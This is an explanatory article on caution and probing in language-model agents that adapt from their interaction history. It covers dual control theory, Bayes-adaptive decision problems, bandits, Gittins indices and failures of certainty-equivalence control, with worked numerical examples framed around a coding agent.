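# Caution versus probing in agents that adapt from their own interaction history

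## How does an agent learn while it acts, if its weights never change?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and in most deployed systems these stay fixed while the agent works. What the agent learns about a new situation therefore affects its later choices through its interaction history, the record of its past actions, observations and rewards, which the model reads as part of its input.

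Each action therefore has an immediate result and also determines what the agent will know at its next choice. An agent that considers only the immediate result may keep acting on a mistake that one quick check would have corrected, but checking everything wastes time on facts that make no difference, and some checks do damage. Control engineers have studied this trade-off since 1960 under the name dual control. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error, call it the problem of exploration and exploitation.

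A coding agent might be asked to change how an unfamiliar software project sorts events by time, without knowing whether the stored times are in UTC or local time. It could edit on a guess, run a test, read the documentation, or ask the person who assigned the task. Real agents have similar options. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes one that takes a single action per turn: list a directory, search, read some lines, edit, run the tests, or submit. When a test runner is available, the agent must run the tests on its latest edits before submitting, but it decides for itself whether to make any other checks.

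### A function from history to action

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy of a fixed-weight agent as

π_θ(a | o, C)

where a is the action, o the latest observation, C the context (everything else the model reads) and θ the weights. With θ fixed, the same observation and context always give the same probabilities. If the agent handles its tenth edit differently from its first, something it read must have changed. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes about in this way. Obeying an instruction in the prompt does not count, on Run and Ding's definition: the context has to carry evidence from which the model can improve later decisions.

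An agent whose weights never change can still be said to learn if its policy depends on its history. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learning algorithm also takes in the complete history and puts out an action, just as such a policy does. What happens inside the network is less certain. One hypothesis is that a single pass through the network carries out some general learning procedure. For older systems, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks, Moeini and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that the network may pick out the training task most similar to the new one and act as if it were facing that task.

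The context has limited room, and many agents lose it between sessions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat reports in *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem*. Notes partly make up for this loss. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes files that Claude can write in one session and read in another. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real coding sessions and found that working notes, such as plans and verification logs, made up 25.1% of agents' interactions with documentation, compared with 1.3% for API reference pages.

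An agent whose weights never change can still learn from its earlier attempts if they are placed in its context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of tasks from one environment at a time. With the weights frozen, they replayed some of its earlier attempts in its context, along with the outcomes. On 22 tasks from the repository of xarray, a Python library, the success rate was 13.4% without the replayed attempts and 39.4% with the best method of choosing them. They scored each task before any experience of it entered the context, so the gain came from earlier tasks in the same repository. The model also spent fewer turns searching and reading code. But it submitted more wrong patches as well as more right ones, and in a database environment it increasingly submitted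 answers without querying the data first. An agent can reuse what it has learned about where things are, but it still has to check whether each new edit works.

### Beliefs, noise and ignorance

Suppose the coding agent begins with a probability of 0.7 that the project stores UTC. This is its prior, the probability it holds before a piece of evidence arrives. It writes a short script that compares one stored record with an event whose time it already knows. Some records came from another system, so the check is imperfect: the script reports a UTC match with probability 0.9 if the project uses UTC, and with probability 0.2 if it uses local time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the total is one. After a match, the probability of UTC is

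(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

and after a mismatch it is about 0.23. These are posteriors, and each becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

The belief state is the physical situation together with the agent's probabilities over what it does not know. In this example, it is the current files plus the 0.91. Control theorists also call it the "hyperstate" or "information state". Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, notes that the information state can be either the full record of past observations and actions or the probability distribution computed from that record. A complete transcript in the context therefore contains all the information in the posterior, but this doesn't mean a language model computes the posterior from it. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested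 four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Checking cannot reduce some kinds of uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further information allows a better forecast of heads than 50%. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty; a plainer word is "noise". Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and evidence can reduce it. A flaky test, one that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code, involves both. By running it many times, the agent can learn how often it fails but not whether it will fail on the next run.

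Whether an uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on the actions available to the agent. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, a position paper, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) observe that an ambiguous request looks like irreducible uncertainty until the agent may ask what the user meant. Apparent ignorance can also turn out to be irreducible, if more information doesn't resolve it. They conclude that the two-way division does not suit language-model agents. That seems too strong for present purposes, because once the permitted actions are fixed, one can still ask whether any of them would reduce a given uncertainty.

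Even when a check could resolve an agent's uncertainty, it is not always worth running. Suppose the coding agent gains 10 points for a correct edit and loses 10 for a wrong one. Editing at once on the likelier guess yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the agent runs the script first and follows whichever hypothesis is then likelier, it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, and the average rises to 7.4. The script is therefore worth running if the penalty for running it is less than 3.4 points. If both results led to the same edit, running it would have no value. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for deciding when a coding agent should ask its user a question, works on a similar principle. It runs code to find out which choices have consequences, and uses the interaction history to judge which questions the user still needs to answer.

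The value of a check also depends on the horizon, the number of decisions still to be made. If ten edits depend on the time format, and none of them would reveal the format, running the script is worth 34 points instead of 3.4.

Much of the theory starts from a simpler problem called the bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know and sees a payoff only from the option it chooses. The coding agent faces a bandit if it can look for relevant code with either a text search or a documentation index and doesn't know how often each succeeds. Neither tool changes the repository, so only the agent's knowledge carries over to the next round. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. If the search succeeds 80% of the time and the index 50%, an agent that uses the index ten times has an expected regret of 10 × (0.8 −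 0.5) = 3 successes.

### Dual effect, caution and probing

An action has a dual effect if it changes future uncertainty as well as the world. The definition comes from control theory, where Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, apply it to any control that can affect the estimation as well as the state. Actions have no dual effect in a well-known class of linear systems that Tse describes, where the controller knows all the coefficients and Gaussian noise disturbs both the system and the measurements. Uncertainty in these systems changes in the same way whatever the controller does, so experimenting has no value.

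Where actions do have a dual effect, uncertainty affects the agent's choice of action in two ways. Caution means limiting an action because its effect is uncertain, as when the coding agent changes one function instead of forty. Probing means choosing an action partly for the information it will yield, such as running the script before changing anything. A small edit followed by a test run does both, since it limits the damage and gives the agent information.

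These ideas go back to four papers from Moscow. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced dual control while comparing the basic problems of automatic control with those of communication theory. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal algorithm in general form. *Theory of dual control* (1961) worked out two cases, including the stabilisation of a linear system, and *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended the algorithm to systems with memory and several inputs and outputs. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with "directive" ones that bring the system to the required state.

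*Caution and probing in stochastic control* (Jacobs and Patchell, 1972) uses the words "caution" and "probing" as a pair in studying two simple problems with known solutions. It concludes that a control law may need terms "described as caution and probing" to allow for the interaction between reducing uncertainty and exercising control. *Stochastic dynamic programming* (Bar-Shalom, 1981) credits both concepts to Feldbaum, so the 1972 paper matters here mainly for its vocabulary.

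### One number and one unknown gain

The smallest problem that shows all this has one quantity to control and one setting to control it with. Suppose the repository runs a service with a queue, and the agent wants the queue to stay at a target length. Part of any deviation from the target carries over to the next reading. The agent can turn a setting, which shifts the queue in proportion to how far the agent turns it, and random traffic adds a disturbance that nobody can foresee. The agent knows how much of the deviation carries over. It does not know how strongly the setting acts, and it may be unsure even of the direction. In symbols:

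x(next) = a·x + b·u + noise

Here x is the deviation, u the agent's adjustment, a the known carry-over and b the unknown gain. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) uses this system as its toy problem. The agent observes x exactly, the noise has mean zero and variance Q, and the prior on b is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Each deviation adds x² to the agent's loss and, in the general case, each adjustment adds U·u².

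Before the agent acts, the next deviation has mean a·x + μ·u and variance σ²u² + Q. The Q is noise, and no choice of u alters it. The σ²u² is ignorance about the gain, and it grows with the square of the adjustment, which is the reason for caution. After the agent has seen the result, the variance of its belief about b falls to

σ²Q / (σ²u² + Q)

so a larger adjustment leaves less uncertainty behind, which is the reason for probing. An adjustment of zero teaches nothing about b. Lecture notes from DTU Compute (2025), *Dual adaptive controllers*, call this the fundamental paradox of adaptive control: good control wants small signals and good estimation wants large ones.

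### Three kinds of agent

Agents facing this system differ in how much of their own uncertainty they take into account.

A certainty-equivalent agent acts as if its current best estimate were the truth. It puts μ in place of b in the formula for a known gain and chooses

u = −aμx / (U + μ²)

A cautious agent also allows for its present uncertainty. It averages the cost of the next step over everything b might be. Apart from terms that do not involve u, that average is 2aμxu + (U + μ² + σ²)u², and its minimum lies at

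u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²)

The only difference is the σ² in the denominator, which shrinks the adjustment as uncertainty grows.

A dual agent also takes future learning into account. It adds the losses from all later steps to the loss from the next step, and it calculates those later losses using the beliefs it expects to hold by then, which depend on what it does now.

To illustrate the difference, let a = 1, x = 10, μ = 0.5, σ² = 0.25 and Q = 25, with no penalty for adjustments.

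| Choice | Adjustment u | Expected squared deviation at the next step | Variance of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the setting alone | 0 | 125 | 0.25 |
| Cautious | −10 | 75 | 0.125 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −20 | 125 | 0.05 |

The cautious agent does best on the next step, while the certainty-equivalent agent does no better than if it had left the setting alone. However, the certainty-equivalent agent learns the gain more precisely. Both agents update their beliefs after every reading, but neither chooses an action in order to learn from the resulting reading. Tse calls such learning "accidental", as opposed to "deliberate".

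The table has no row for the dual agent because its choice depends on how many decisions remain. With one decision left, the dual agent acts exactly like the cautious agent because it has no later chance to use what it learns. With more decisions left, the two can choose differently, most visibly when the best estimate of the gain is zero. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated a two-step case like this, using the system above with an added constant. The certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers both made a first adjustment of 0 because their best estimate was that the control had no effect. The best first adjustment was 1.67. On average, this adjustment doesn't improve the next reading, so the only reason to make it is to learn the gain in time for the second step.

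Bar-Shalom finds that uncertainty makes control less aggressive in some problems and more aggressive in others, so looking ahead does not always favour bolder action. The dual agent is also hard to build, because the exact calculation is feasible for only a few simple systems. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, reports that many practical designs add some form of probing to a cautious controller.

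## What would an agent with unlimited computing power do?

With unlimited computing power, a dual agent could compare every available plan, including plans whose later steps depend on results it has not yet seen. It would still not know the rules that govern its surroundings, but it could include its uncertainty about them in the problem it solves. The rules of this larger problem are all known.

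### Turning unknown rules into a known problem

The coding agent that gives UTC a probability of 0.7 doesn't know which format the project uses, but it can calculate how likely each result of its script is. A match has probability 0.69, the denominator in the earlier calculation, and would raise the agent's probability of UTC to 0.913. A mismatch has probability 0.31 and would lower it to 0.226. The agent therefore knows, before running the script, which two values its belief could move to and how likely each is.

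A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Standard methods solve such a problem when the agent knows the odds. When it doesn't, they still apply to the belief state, though not to the physical situation alone. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) defines the rewards and transitions for this version of the problem. The reward for an action is the average of its rewards under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities. The chance of an observation is averaged the same way, and once the observation arrives, Bayes' rule determines the next belief. This turns a problem with unknown rules into a known problem over belief states, called a Bayes-adaptive decision problem.

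### The Bellman equation over belief states

The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed the standard method for problems of this kind, dynamic programming, in the 1950s. It rests on an equation that relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow. Over belief states, with n decisions left, the equation is

V_n(s, β) = max over a of [ r(s, β, a) + Σ_o P(o | s, β, a) · V_{n−1}(s′, β′) ]

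with V_0 = 0. Its parts are as follows.

- V_n(s, β) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from n more decisions, starting in situation s with belief β.
- r(s, β, a) is the reward it expects at once from action a.
- o is anything it might observe next, including the reward and the new situation, and P(o | s, β, a) is the probability of observing it.
- s′ and β′ are the situation and the belief after that observation.

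The agent solves the equation backwards. It finds the best last decision, and the value of that decision, for every belief it could hold by then. It uses those values to find the best second-to-last decision, and repeats the process until it reaches the present. If the problem has no end, the second term is multiplied by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, so a reward t rounds away is multiplied by d^t.

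The earlier calculation of the script's value was a small case of this. After a match, the best edit is worth 10 × 0.913 − 10 × 0.087 = 8.26 points. After a mismatch, the other edit is best, worth 10 × 0.774 − 10 × 0.226 = 5.48 points. Weighted by the probabilities of a match (0.69) and a mismatch (0.31), these average 7.4 points, as before.

### One construction with two names

Control engineers and computer scientists reached this equation in different ways. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit the solution to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Robert Kalaba, in which the algorithm's state pairs the physical state with an "information pattern" that summarises the past. Duff and Barto call this pair a hyperstate, and they equate the conflict between exploring and exploiting with Feldbaum's problem of dual control. J. J. Martin developed the Bayesian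 treatment of Markov decision processes in a 1967 book. The name "Bayes-adaptive" comes from Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), on computational procedures for these problems.

Klenske and Hennig state that dual control is the same idea that machine learning researchers now call Bayesian reinforcement learning. Each term in one has a counterpart in the other, as the example of the service with the queue shows.

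| | Dual control | Bayes-adaptive decision problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does not know | Coefficients, such as the gain b | The odds of each next situation and reward |
| Belief state | The deviation x, with the mean and variance of b | The situation, with counts of what followed each action |
| How beliefs change | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule |
| Aim | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected reward |

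Control textbooks write the equation with a minimum instead of a maximum and squared errors instead of rewards. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, Ritschel (2026) solves this form backwards, starting from the cautious controller's last step and substituting that step's squared error into the equation to find the decision before it.

### A known option against an unknown one

Suppose the coding agent must look something up once in each round. A text search that it knows well earns 0.6 points a round on average. A new documentation index either works, for 1 point, or fails, for 0. The agent has never used the index and considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is a uniform prior. After S successes and F failures, Bayes' rule gives an estimated success rate of

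(S + 1) / (S + F + 2)

so the estimate starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success and falls to 1/3 after one failure. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, set out the Bellman equation for success-or-failure options like this one, with patients in place of lookups.

An agent that looks only at the next round compares 0.5 with 0.6 and stays with the search. It learns nothing about the index from searching, so it makes the same comparison every round and never tries the index. Certainty-equivalent and cautious agents both behave this way.

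With four rounds to go, the best plan that begins with the index looks like this. The pair in brackets gives the successes and failures so far, and "worth" means the expected reward from the remaining rounds.

```
Round 1: try the index (0,0)
├─ success, 1/2 → (1,0), 3 rounds left: index again, worth 2.067
│  ├─ success, 2/3 → (2,0), 2 rounds left: index again, worth 1.5
│  │  ├─ success, 3/4 → (3,0), 1 round left: index, worth 0.8
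│  │  └─ failure, 1/4 → (2,1), 1 round left: either, worth 0.6
│  └─ failure, 1/3 → (1,1), 2 rounds left: search, worth 1.2
└─ failure, 1/2 → (0,1), 3 rounds left: search, worth 1.8
```

The arithmetic starts at the deepest branches. After three successes the estimate is 4/5, so the last round is worth 0.8. After two successes and a failure it is 3/5, exactly the value of the search. With two successes and two rounds left, using the index is therefore worth

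3/4 + 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.5

One success and one failure bring the estimate back to 1/2 with two rounds left. Using the index would then be worth 1.1 and the search 1.2, so the agent goes back to the search. Moving up a level, a success in the first round leaves the agent with

2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067

After a failure in the first round, trying the index again would be worth 1.533, and three rounds of searching are worth 1.8. The whole plan is then worth

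1/2 + 1/2 × 2.067 + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433

Four rounds of searching are worth 2.4, so the agent should try the index. The same calculation for other horizons gives the following values.

| Rounds | Search only | Index first | Given up in round 1 | Expected gain later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 | 0.1 | 0.187 |

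The first try always loses 0.1 in immediate expected reward, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. The expected gain from trying grows with the horizon, because a success is worth more when there are more rounds left in which to use the index. The gain first exceeds the loss when the horizon reaches four rounds.

The four-round plan earns more than searching on average, but less for most values of p, the true success rate of the index. The plan earns 1.8 + 0.4p + 0.4p² + 0.4p³ + p⁴, while searching earns 2.4. At p = 0.3 the plan earns 1.97, and at p = 0.9 it earns 3.43. The two are equal at p = 0.6, so under a uniform prior there is a 60% chance that the agent would have done better by only searching. Averaging the formula over all values of p gives 2.433 again, which confirms the result from the tree.

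### Why exploration needs no bonus

Nothing in the example rewards the agent for learning. Many practical methods add such a reward, a bonus for options whose value is uncertain. The second term of the Bellman equation already includes the benefit of information, because a better-informed agent makes better choices later and gets more reward from them. According to Wang and colleagues, reducing uncertainty is valuable only for the extra reward it makes possible.

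Adding a bonus would count that benefit twice. Suppose the agent adds 0.11 to the value of trying the index for the first time. With one round left, it would compare 0.61 with 0.6 and try the index, giving up 0.1 points for knowledge it can never use. With three rounds left, it would also try the index, although the search is slightly better by the correct calculation. Bonuses are useful to agents that cannot look ahead. Wang and colleagues describe such rules as using uncertainty as a proxy for lookahead.

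The second term also contains every other consequence of acting under uncertainty, including the harm from a probe that goes wrong, if the agent's hypotheses allow for such harm. The agent does not need separate rules for caution and probing, although control theorists can split the expected cost into parts that correspond to caution and probing.

### How many beliefs are there?

The tree above was small enough to solve by hand because only one option was unknown. With K unknown options that each either succeed or fail, a belief is a list of 2K counts, the number of successes and failures for each option. The number of beliefs the agent could hold when making a choice during T rounds is the number of ways to pick 2K things from T + 2K − 1.

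| Unknown options | 4 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 4.4 million |
| 3 | 84 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 1,771 | about 2.5 × 10²² |

A laptop can store a value for each of 4.4 million beliefs, but no computer can do so for 10²². *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the growth as order h^(2n) for n options and h steps, which is polynomial in the horizon but exponential in the number of options. Duff and Barto describe the growth as exponential in the horizon, which is true of the tree of possible histories. With two unknown options, each round has four possible outcomes, so there are about 10⁶⁰ possible histories of 100 rounds. In a bandit, the order of results doesn't matter, so different histories often lead to the same belief, and there are only a few million beliefs in total. Few agents have problems that simplify this way, and a coding agent's beliefs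 about a repository, for example, can't be summarized by a few counts of successes and failures.

The two-option problem was known to be hard long before computers could tackle it. According to Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, William Thompson first stated it in 1933. Jacko also quotes the statistician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the war that somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as an act of intellectual sabotage. Jacko's calculations show that exact solutions are feasible for much larger two-option problems than researchers commonly believe. Their pessimism is justified, however, for problems with many options.

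One large class of bandits does have an efficient exact solution. John Gittins and David Jones proved in 1974 that, with discounted rewards and no final round, an agent can act optimally by computing a number for each option separately and choosing the option with the highest. This number, the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between the payment and the option. By the formula in Villar and colleagues, a calculation cut off at 100 rounds takes about 4,900 steps, however many options there are. The theorem requires each option to stay unchanged while the agent is not using it, so it does not cover an agent whose edits change the repository for all its later actions.

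### Exact answers for a few systems

In control problems the belief is usually a continuous distribution, and there may be no finite list of possible beliefs. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, points out that even storing the function V becomes a major difficulty when its argument is a probability distribution. According to Åström, this is why the intense interest in the general theory in the 1960s ended in despair. If every uncertainty is Gaussian, the means, variances and covariances of the unknowns are enough to describe the belief. Even then, Åström judged the equation solvable for only one unknown coefficient, or two at most.

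The queue from the previous section has only one unknown, the gain b, but it still can't be solved exactly. Klenske and Hennig work through its two-step version. The second adjustment follows the cautious formula, using the mean and variance that the agent will hold after seeing the first result. Both depend on the first adjustment, so the expected cost is the average of a ratio of polynomials, which has no closed formula. They estimated it by drawing many random values of the gain and the noise. For the belief they examined, the average cost was lowest on either side of zero rather than at zero, so the agent should move the setting in one direction or the other, even though doing nothing looks safer.

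Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the dual control law numerically for longer horizons. In an integrator, the whole deviation carries over to the next step (a = 1). The belief state consists of the deviation, the estimated gain and the variance of that estimate. When adjustments carry no penalty, a change of units reduces these three numbers to two, the deviation divided by the standard deviation of the noise and the estimated gain divided by its own standard deviation. In the earlier numerical example, these are 2 and 1. A grid over two numbers is small enough for a computer to fill in backwards, one horizon at a time. Each further unknown coefficient adds at least two more numbers, a mean and a variance, and the grid soon becomes too large.

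Wang and colleagues report that, for general problems, no efficient method can compute the optimal strategy or even approximate it with a guarantee. Practical agents therefore have to use approximate planners without that guarantee.

### Optimal for which prior?

An agent with unlimited computing power would still need a prior, which computation cannot supply. The solution of the Bellman equation maximises reward averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible, each weighted by its prior probability. If those weights are badly wrong, the agent will follow a bad plan even if it solves the equation exactly.

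Suppose the agent starts out overconfident about the index, as sure as if it had already seen 49 successes and 49 failures. Its estimate is still 0.5, as it was under the uniform prior, but after k successes in a row it rises only to (50 + k) / (100 + k), which does not exceed the search's 0.6 until k reaches 26. With 26 rounds or fewer, no run of results could make the index look better than the search while a round remained to use it, so the optimal agent never tries it. If the index in fact never fails, this agent earns 15.6 points over 26 rounds, while an agent with a uniform prior tries the index at once and earns 26.

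Overconfident optimism is easier to correct than overconfident pessimism. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 0.8, held as firmly as if it had seen 79 successes and 19 failures, while the index's true success rate is 0.3. If three tries in ten succeed, the estimate drops below 0.6 after 67 tries. By then the agent has lost about 20 points, but the losses end because using the index gives it evidence against its belief. The pessimistic agent gets no such evidence because it doesn't use the index.

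A prior can also give the true hypothesis a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule it then stays at zero whatever the agent observes. For example, an agent that is certain the index works exactly half the time will keep that estimate even after a thousand successes. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) states the standard assumption that the process generating the data is one of the hypotheses the system considers.

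Some control theorists avoid weights over hypotheses by planning for the worst case. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, treats control as a game in which an opponent picks both the unknown coefficients and the disturbances, and is penalized for large disturbances. The Bellman equation of this game has an explicit solution for a narrow class of systems, in which the controller measures the state exactly, adjusts without penalty, and knows everything about the effect of its adjustments except whether that effect is positive or negative.

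In Rantzer's solution, the controller compares the evidence from past data with a threshold that grows with the square of the current deviation. If the evidence is strong enough, the controller acts as if the best-supported model were true, which is called certainty equivalence. Otherwise it randomises. In the one-dimensional case with no evidence, it can toss a coin to choose between two opposite adjustments, each large enough to cancel the deviation that carries over. Apart from disturbances, the adjustment either cancels or doubles that deviation, and the controller can tell from either result which way to push next. Deliberate experiment is thus optimal in this game until the evidence is strong enough, after which certainty equivalence is optimal. The method still requires a list of possible models that includes the true one, and it gives full weight to the worst models on that list,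 however unlikely they are.

### Settling on the worse option for ever

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild proved that an optimal agent may never find the better option, even with no final round. In his model, a seller chooses among a few prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. A seller who follows the optimal policy, and who values later profits less than earlier ones, may end up charging the wrong price forever. This is a case of incomplete learning, in which estimates or choices settle permanently on a wrong answer. Later economists extended the result to much wider sets of actions.

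The same thing can happen with the search and the documentation index. If the rounds never end and the discount factor is 0.99, so that each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the Gittins index of the search is 0.6, its guaranteed reward. Villar and colleagues give a Gittins index of 0.870 for an untried option with a uniform prior, 0.701 after one failure, and 0.567 after two. The agent therefore tries the documentation index, tries it again if it fails, and switches to the search if it fails twice. After that it sees no more results from the documentation index, so its belief and its choice stay the same in every later round.

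If the true success rate is 0.8, the first two tries both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so one agent in 25 will give up at that point and use the worse option forever. Other unlucky starts have the same effect. For example, the value is 0.581 after one success and three failures, and including the agents that stop there brings the share that give up above 5%.

Given its beliefs, the agent is right to stop. After two failures it estimates the success rate at 1/4 and gives a probability of 0.4³ = 0.064 to the documentation index being better than the search, so it knows that stopping may be a permanent mistake. But learning the true rate at that point would gain it only 0.64 points on average over the whole discounted future. One more try loses 0.35 points on average and reveals much less than the true rate. Even a success would raise the estimate only to 0.4, so the agent would have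 to keep losing points on further tries before it had a reason to prefer the index.

A more patient agent, with a discount factor closer to 1, stops trying only after more failures and has a smaller chance of settling on the worse option. That chance never reaches zero while the factor is below 1, because after a long enough run of failures the expected gain from another try is always too small to justify it.

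Whether this counts as a defect depends on what the agent is for. Jacko distinguishes schools of bandit research by the goal they set for the agent. The school that follows the statistician Herbert Robbins gives priority to identifying the better option over collecting rewards along the way. The schools of Gittins and of Donald Berry weigh learning against collecting rewards, and the discount factor or the horizon sets the balance. Villar and colleagues note that an agent that must bring its average regret per round to zero in every possible world has to keep trying every option for ever, even those that look hopeless.

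In simulated clinical trials, Villar and colleagues found that bandit rules gave more patients the better treatment than fixed randomisation did, but the trials had much less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference between treatments). As a compromise, they proposed randomising patients to the standard treatment at a fixed rate and letting a bandit rule choose among the experimental ones.

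## What goes wrong when an agent treats its best guess as the truth?

Exact planning takes too much computation for most agents, so many practical designs use certainty equivalence, in which the agent acts as if its best guess were true and learns only what its actions happen to reveal. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, ask whether learning then "takes care of itself". It does in some problems, but in others the agent can settle permanently on a wrong action while every new result matches its predictions.

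### Giving up on the better option

Suppose a coding agent has two unfamiliar search tools. One finds the right code 60% of the time and the other 40%. The agent tries each tool once and from then on uses whichever has the higher observed success rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better tool fails its trial and the worse tool succeeds. The better tool's observed rate is then 0%. The worse tool's observed rate will fall towards 40%, but it can't reach 0% because it includes one success, so the agent never uses the better tool again.

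Both trials fail with probability 0.24. If the agent then tosses a coin to choose a tool each round until one succeeds, the worse tool succeeds first 40% of the time. These ties add 0.096 to the probability of settling on the worse tool, so more than a quarter of these agents end up with it permanently.

The optimal agent in the previous section also gave up on the better option sometimes, but it considered the value of another try, so more patient agents gave up less often. The greedy agent ignores that value, so its risk of giving up on the better option is 16% however many rounds remain. A greedy agent that does give up on it loses 0.2 successes a round, or about 200 over 1,000 rounds.

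Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when a greedy agent avoids this. They assume that the agent has a finite list of possible payoff patterns, one of which is true, and always acts on the pattern that best fits its data. The danger comes from a "decoy", a false pattern in which an option that is really inferior appears best, while its payoff is the same as in reality. If two tools have true success rates of 60% and 40%, a pattern of 30% and 40% is a decoy, because an agent that uses only the second tool will see a 40% success rate under either pattern.

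If the list contains a decoy, a greedy agent that starts with one trial of each option has some chance of getting stuck on it forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Without a decoy, its expected regret grows only logarithmically. For example, an agent that knows the two success rates add up to 100% faces no decoy, because the more it uses the worse tool, the more certain it becomes that the other one succeeds 60% of the time.

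The theorem is little help in estimating how often greedy agents fail, since the guaranteed chance of getting stuck can be extremely small. Slivkins and colleagues also show that almost any reasonable algorithm succeeds when there is no decoy, so a greedy agent's success in those cases is little evidence in favor of being greedy.

### Estimates that stop moving

When an agent adjusts a continuous setting, each adjustment gives some information about the others, so it might seem safer than an agent choosing between separate tools. Early evidence was encouraging. In *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, Taylor and Anderson (1976) simulated a certainty-equivalent controller in a linear model with two unknown coefficients. The control converged to the right value, although the coefficient estimates converged very slowly, if at all. They conjectured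 that the control would always converge to the right value.

*Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) disproved the conjecture. According to Keskin and Zeevi, the controller in the paper's counterexample gets stuck at the edge of its permitted range. To see how that can happen, suppose an agent wants a reading of 0 from a system whose reading equals its setting plus noise, so the right setting is 0. The agent knows only that the relation is a straight line, and it can choose settings from −2 to 2.

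1. It tries a setting of 1 and, because of noise, reads 3.
2. It tries a setting of 2 and reads 2.
3. The line through these two points slopes downwards and reaches 0 at a setting of 4. The agent can't go that high, so it chooses 2 again.

Further readings at 2 average about 2, but the fitted line still passes through the one bad reading at 1. As long as the average at 2 stays between 0 and 3, the line slopes downwards and the agent stays where it is.

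Keskin and Zeevi show that this kind of failure does not depend on limits to the control. Their basic model is

y = θ·x + noise

where x is the agent's control, y is the response and θ is an unknown sensitivity. The agent estimates θ by least squares, which here means dividing the sum of all past x·y by the sum of all past x². It then chooses the control that would be ideal if the estimate were correct. In their main example the ideal control is θ − 1. The true θ is 2.5, so the agent should end up at 1.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the agent starts with a control of 1.

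In 20% of 2,000 runs of 10,000 periods each, the estimate converged to 1 and the control to 0. Those same runs remained stuck when extended to 30,000 periods.

When the control is 0, the response is pure noise, whatever θ is. An agent whose estimate is exactly 1 chooses a control of 0, learns nothing, and keeps its estimate. Keskin and Zeevi call this the uninformative estimate. Learning is also slow near it, because the information from each observation is proportional to the square of the control. At an estimate of 1.1, the control is 0.1, and the agent needs 225 observations to learn as much as it would from one at the ideal control of 1.5.

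They prove that only two outcomes are possible in the long run. Either the sum of x² grows without limit and the estimate converges to the truth, or the sum stays finite and the estimate converges to the uninformative value. The second outcome has a nonzero probability unless the agent can rule out the uninformative estimate in advance. For example, if the agent knew from the start that θ was at least 1.5, it would never choose a control near 0, and its estimate would converge to the truth.

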